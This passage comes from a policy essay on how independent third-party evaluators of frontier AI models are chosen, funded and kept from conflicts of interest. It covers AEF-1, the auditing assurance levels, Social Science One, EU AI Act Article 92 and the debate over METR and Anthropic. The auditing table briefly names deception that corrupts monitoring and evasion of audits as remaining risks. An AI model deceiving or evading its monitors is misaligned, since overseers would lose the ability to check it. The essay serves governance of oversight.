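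SecureBio, a member that tests models' biological capabilities, has explained how it applies AEF-1. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its reports. It accepts money from some companies to cover costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses who paid. Developers see the reports early and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavorable. SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 to protect its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and reports only overall scores on the rest so that developers can't train on particular items.

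AEF-1 therefore removes most of the developer's control over what gets published and part of its control over what gets studied. The developer still decides who gets access and when that access ends.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed its open letter at first, and more than 200 had signed later. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Each company should take in several organizations with different views and let them say publicly where they disagree. Redaction should have a time limit, and a company should use it only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security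 or public safety.

To protect evaluators from pressure, the letter also says they should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, and should be able to speak to the board without the company filtering what they say. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would continue through such a dispute. These conditions would remove nearly all of the developer's control over publication and much of its control over topics. They would also make it harder to end access as a punishment. But the company would still choose the evaluators, and the letter has no specific rule about what the company may log.

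*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits, goes furthest. It defines four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | Who audits | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months, mostly through the API | One organization or small team, with ordinary conflict disclosures | Any deliberate concealment |
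| 2 | Months, with some model internals, documents and interviews | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods and varied revenue | Sophisticated fraud or secret training runs |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous, with inspections at short notice | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

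METR's study of research at Anthropic roughly resembles the second level. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. The top two were not yet feasible in January, and it considered 2027 the earliest possible year for both.

At the first level, the company keeps most of its control. By the third, the auditors decide what to examine, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. The company still chooses its auditor until the fourth level. This order is odd, because the choice of auditor is the easiest decision to hand over. An outside body could assign auditors to companies now, at any level, whereas a full record of a company's computing power needs technology that doesn't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that letting companies choose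 their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries.

### The job offer that AEF-1 misses

Bak-Coleman, who led the research on undisclosed industry ties in social media studies, criticized AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) for ignoring decades of experience with conflicts of interest in other fields. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

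This has already happened in METR's study of Anthropic, where one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer was "no", which was accurate. The question didn't require METR to disclose the talks, but METR did, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. AEF-1 also has a general condition that evaluators disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers a job offer even though no specific question does.

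But disclosure is the mildest remedy, and the prospect of a job is a serious conflict. Credit analysts became lenient shortly before they changed employers. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with a tie to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator with a job offer could explain the data to colleagues and leave the conclusions to them.

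AEF-1 also doesn't bar a developer from controlling an organization that evaluates its competitor, but the evaluator would have to disclose the developer's stake. Bak-Coleman gives Goodfire as an example. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers, but the announcements don't indicate that it has any control over Goodfire.

Better disclosure questions could fix these gaps. Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. A disclosure form can't remove that incentive while the company decides whom to invite.

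### Dividing the work

In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed a way to divide these decisions, in the study that found researchers had dropped whole agendas for lack of a suitable model. Developers would build a research API, an interface with extra functions for safety work, such as log-probabilities, fine-tuning and access to several versions of a model. They would keep the weights, which resolves the main security concern. Outsiders would review applications to reduce the risk that the company favored people it liked.

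This design takes the choice of researchers away from the developer, and with it much of the choice of topics. The developer would still run the interface, so it could read the researchers' prompts and close their accounts.

Google DeepMind has tested a partial answer to the first of these problems. Three of its staff say that in this design "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and that the collaborators published the method but no score. A 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute was much further from real use. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, in place of the frontier model, and five rows from another dataset in place of the confidential biosecurity test. The technique is progressing, but it has produced no published result that a regulator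 could use.

Other proposals deal with funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company. But if the trade body also decided who got the money, evaluators would have to stay on good terms with the whole industry.

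The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation objects that safety claims about AI rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. The clearinghouse would be a broker in the full sense, but its weakness is that a developer could still refuse access to an evaluator it had accredited and funded.

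### Social Science One

Facebook's experiment with a broker shows how serious that weakness can be. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily launched Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held and negotiate what the company would share. In return, the members gave up the right to publish from that data. Other researchers would apply for access, and the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, would organize the review of their proposals. Charitable foundations would pay, and Facebook would have no right to approve the papers.

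On paper, the company had given up the decisions that matter most to independent research. It had kept the data.

The council announced the first dozen projects in April 2019, but the main dataset, about links shared on Facebook, still wasn't ready. That August the foundations gave Facebook until the end of September to deliver it. Facebook missed the deadline, and the foundations began to withdraw. In December the project's European advisers publicly called the situation untenable.

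Facebook finally released the dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links, but the company had added random noise to the figures so that nobody could identify individual users. The noise matters little for a link that millions of people saw, but it can hide patterns in the data for a link that only a few hundred saw. The dataset also left out many American users. This became known only in September 2021, after a researcher in Italy noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published.

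Facebook's lawyers had reason to be careful, because US regulators fined the company $5 billion over users' privacy in July 2019, while the researchers were waiting. But the broker could not judge how much of the delay was necessary, make the company work faster, or check that the data was complete.

An AI broker that hands out credits for public models would have an easier job than Social Science One did, because it could readily tell if a credit was missing and buy a replacement. If it had to obtain early models or internal records, it would be in the same position as Social Science One.

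The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required the largest online platforms to give data to researchers whom a national regulator has approved to study certain risks. A platform that doesn't have the data, or thinks that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, can ask the regulator to change the request, but the regulator decides whether to do so.

### What European law lets outsiders demand

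EU law gives outside researchers no comparable right for AI models. It combines a voluntary code of practice with investigative powers for the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the models' most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the models' chains of thought.

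The code also bars the developer from training on evaluators' prompts without permission or punishing evaluators for testing in good faith. The developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, but it can take longer if publication would materially increase the danger.

These rules limit the developer's control over logging, publication and the end of access, the decisions that are hardest for a broker to take over. The developer can still select the evaluators if it publishes its criteria. Social Science One, by contrast, selected researchers independently but had little control over anything else.

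It isn't settled who counts as an independent evaluator under the code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss that question at a workshop planned for July. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on the discussion, not a binding rule.

The Commission's own powers are stronger. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, or if documents don't show whether the developer is complying. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

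It is less clear how deep that access goes. Article 92(3) covers access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code," but doesn't mention model weights or on-site work. On 12 March 2026 the Commission issued a draft regulation on the details, which covers access to weights, access to infrastructure and employee-level access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, responded that outside evaluators usually get only black-box access and that this makes their findings less reliable.

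Implementing rules can't give the Commission more power than the Act itself does. Weights fit fairly easily under "technical means", but a developer might argue that employee-level access does not.

If the Commission uses Article 92, the developer can't choose the evaluator or the topic, and it can't end the investigation by closing an account. No company has voluntarily given up that much control. But Article 92 is a power to investigate, and it doesn't help a university team that wants to study how chatbots affect teenagers.

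### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, naming METR as an example. He cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought the comparison was indefensible.

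Gyges started with social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that also hosts some company staff. Gyges argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. METR is also small, with about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

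METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges valued in the millions. It also has an indirect link to Anthropic through donors. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had funded. Gyges suspected that everyone had understood the money would end up at METR but admitted having no proof. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

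Revocable access seems to be a more important objection than Gyges thought. Gyges put it last and considered it the least of the objections. Anthropic can expel METR, and METR knows this, whereas a bank can't expel a government supervisor.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. Other critics focus on shared beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much AI safety research. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces much of the AI Evaluator Forum's membership to the same donors and describes a revolving door between its members and the industry.

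Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate. It can't publish everything that bears on safety, such as details of computing power and training, so it wants informed outsiders to study that material inside the company and publish their judgments. Anthropic has no veto over the reports, and METR can tell readers about redactions that matter.

These safeguards address some of the objections better than others. METR's staff don't get richer from the free credits, so the credits are weak evidence of bribery, but they make METR's research depend on the companies it evaluates. Disclosure helps readers take friendships into account, although few readers could judge how much weight to give them. Believing that AI is very dangerous hardly makes people lenient toward AI companies, but evaluators who share that belief may all neglect the same ordinary harms.

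The best argument in METR's favor is that it has criticized Anthropic's evidence and wording in public, and Anthropic has kept working with it. But in its recent reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, which gave the company no reason to delay a profitable model. The arrangement will face a harder test if METR concludes that Anthropic should not release something.

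Anthropic could make expulsion less of a threat without waiting for a law. It could promise access for a fixed term, say two years, and agree that only an outside arbitrator could end it early, for a specific breach such as a leak. It could also let someone else choose the next evaluator.

It has instead been adding evaluators itself. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are already working with it, and it is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's do, but Accenture announced a multiyear business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.
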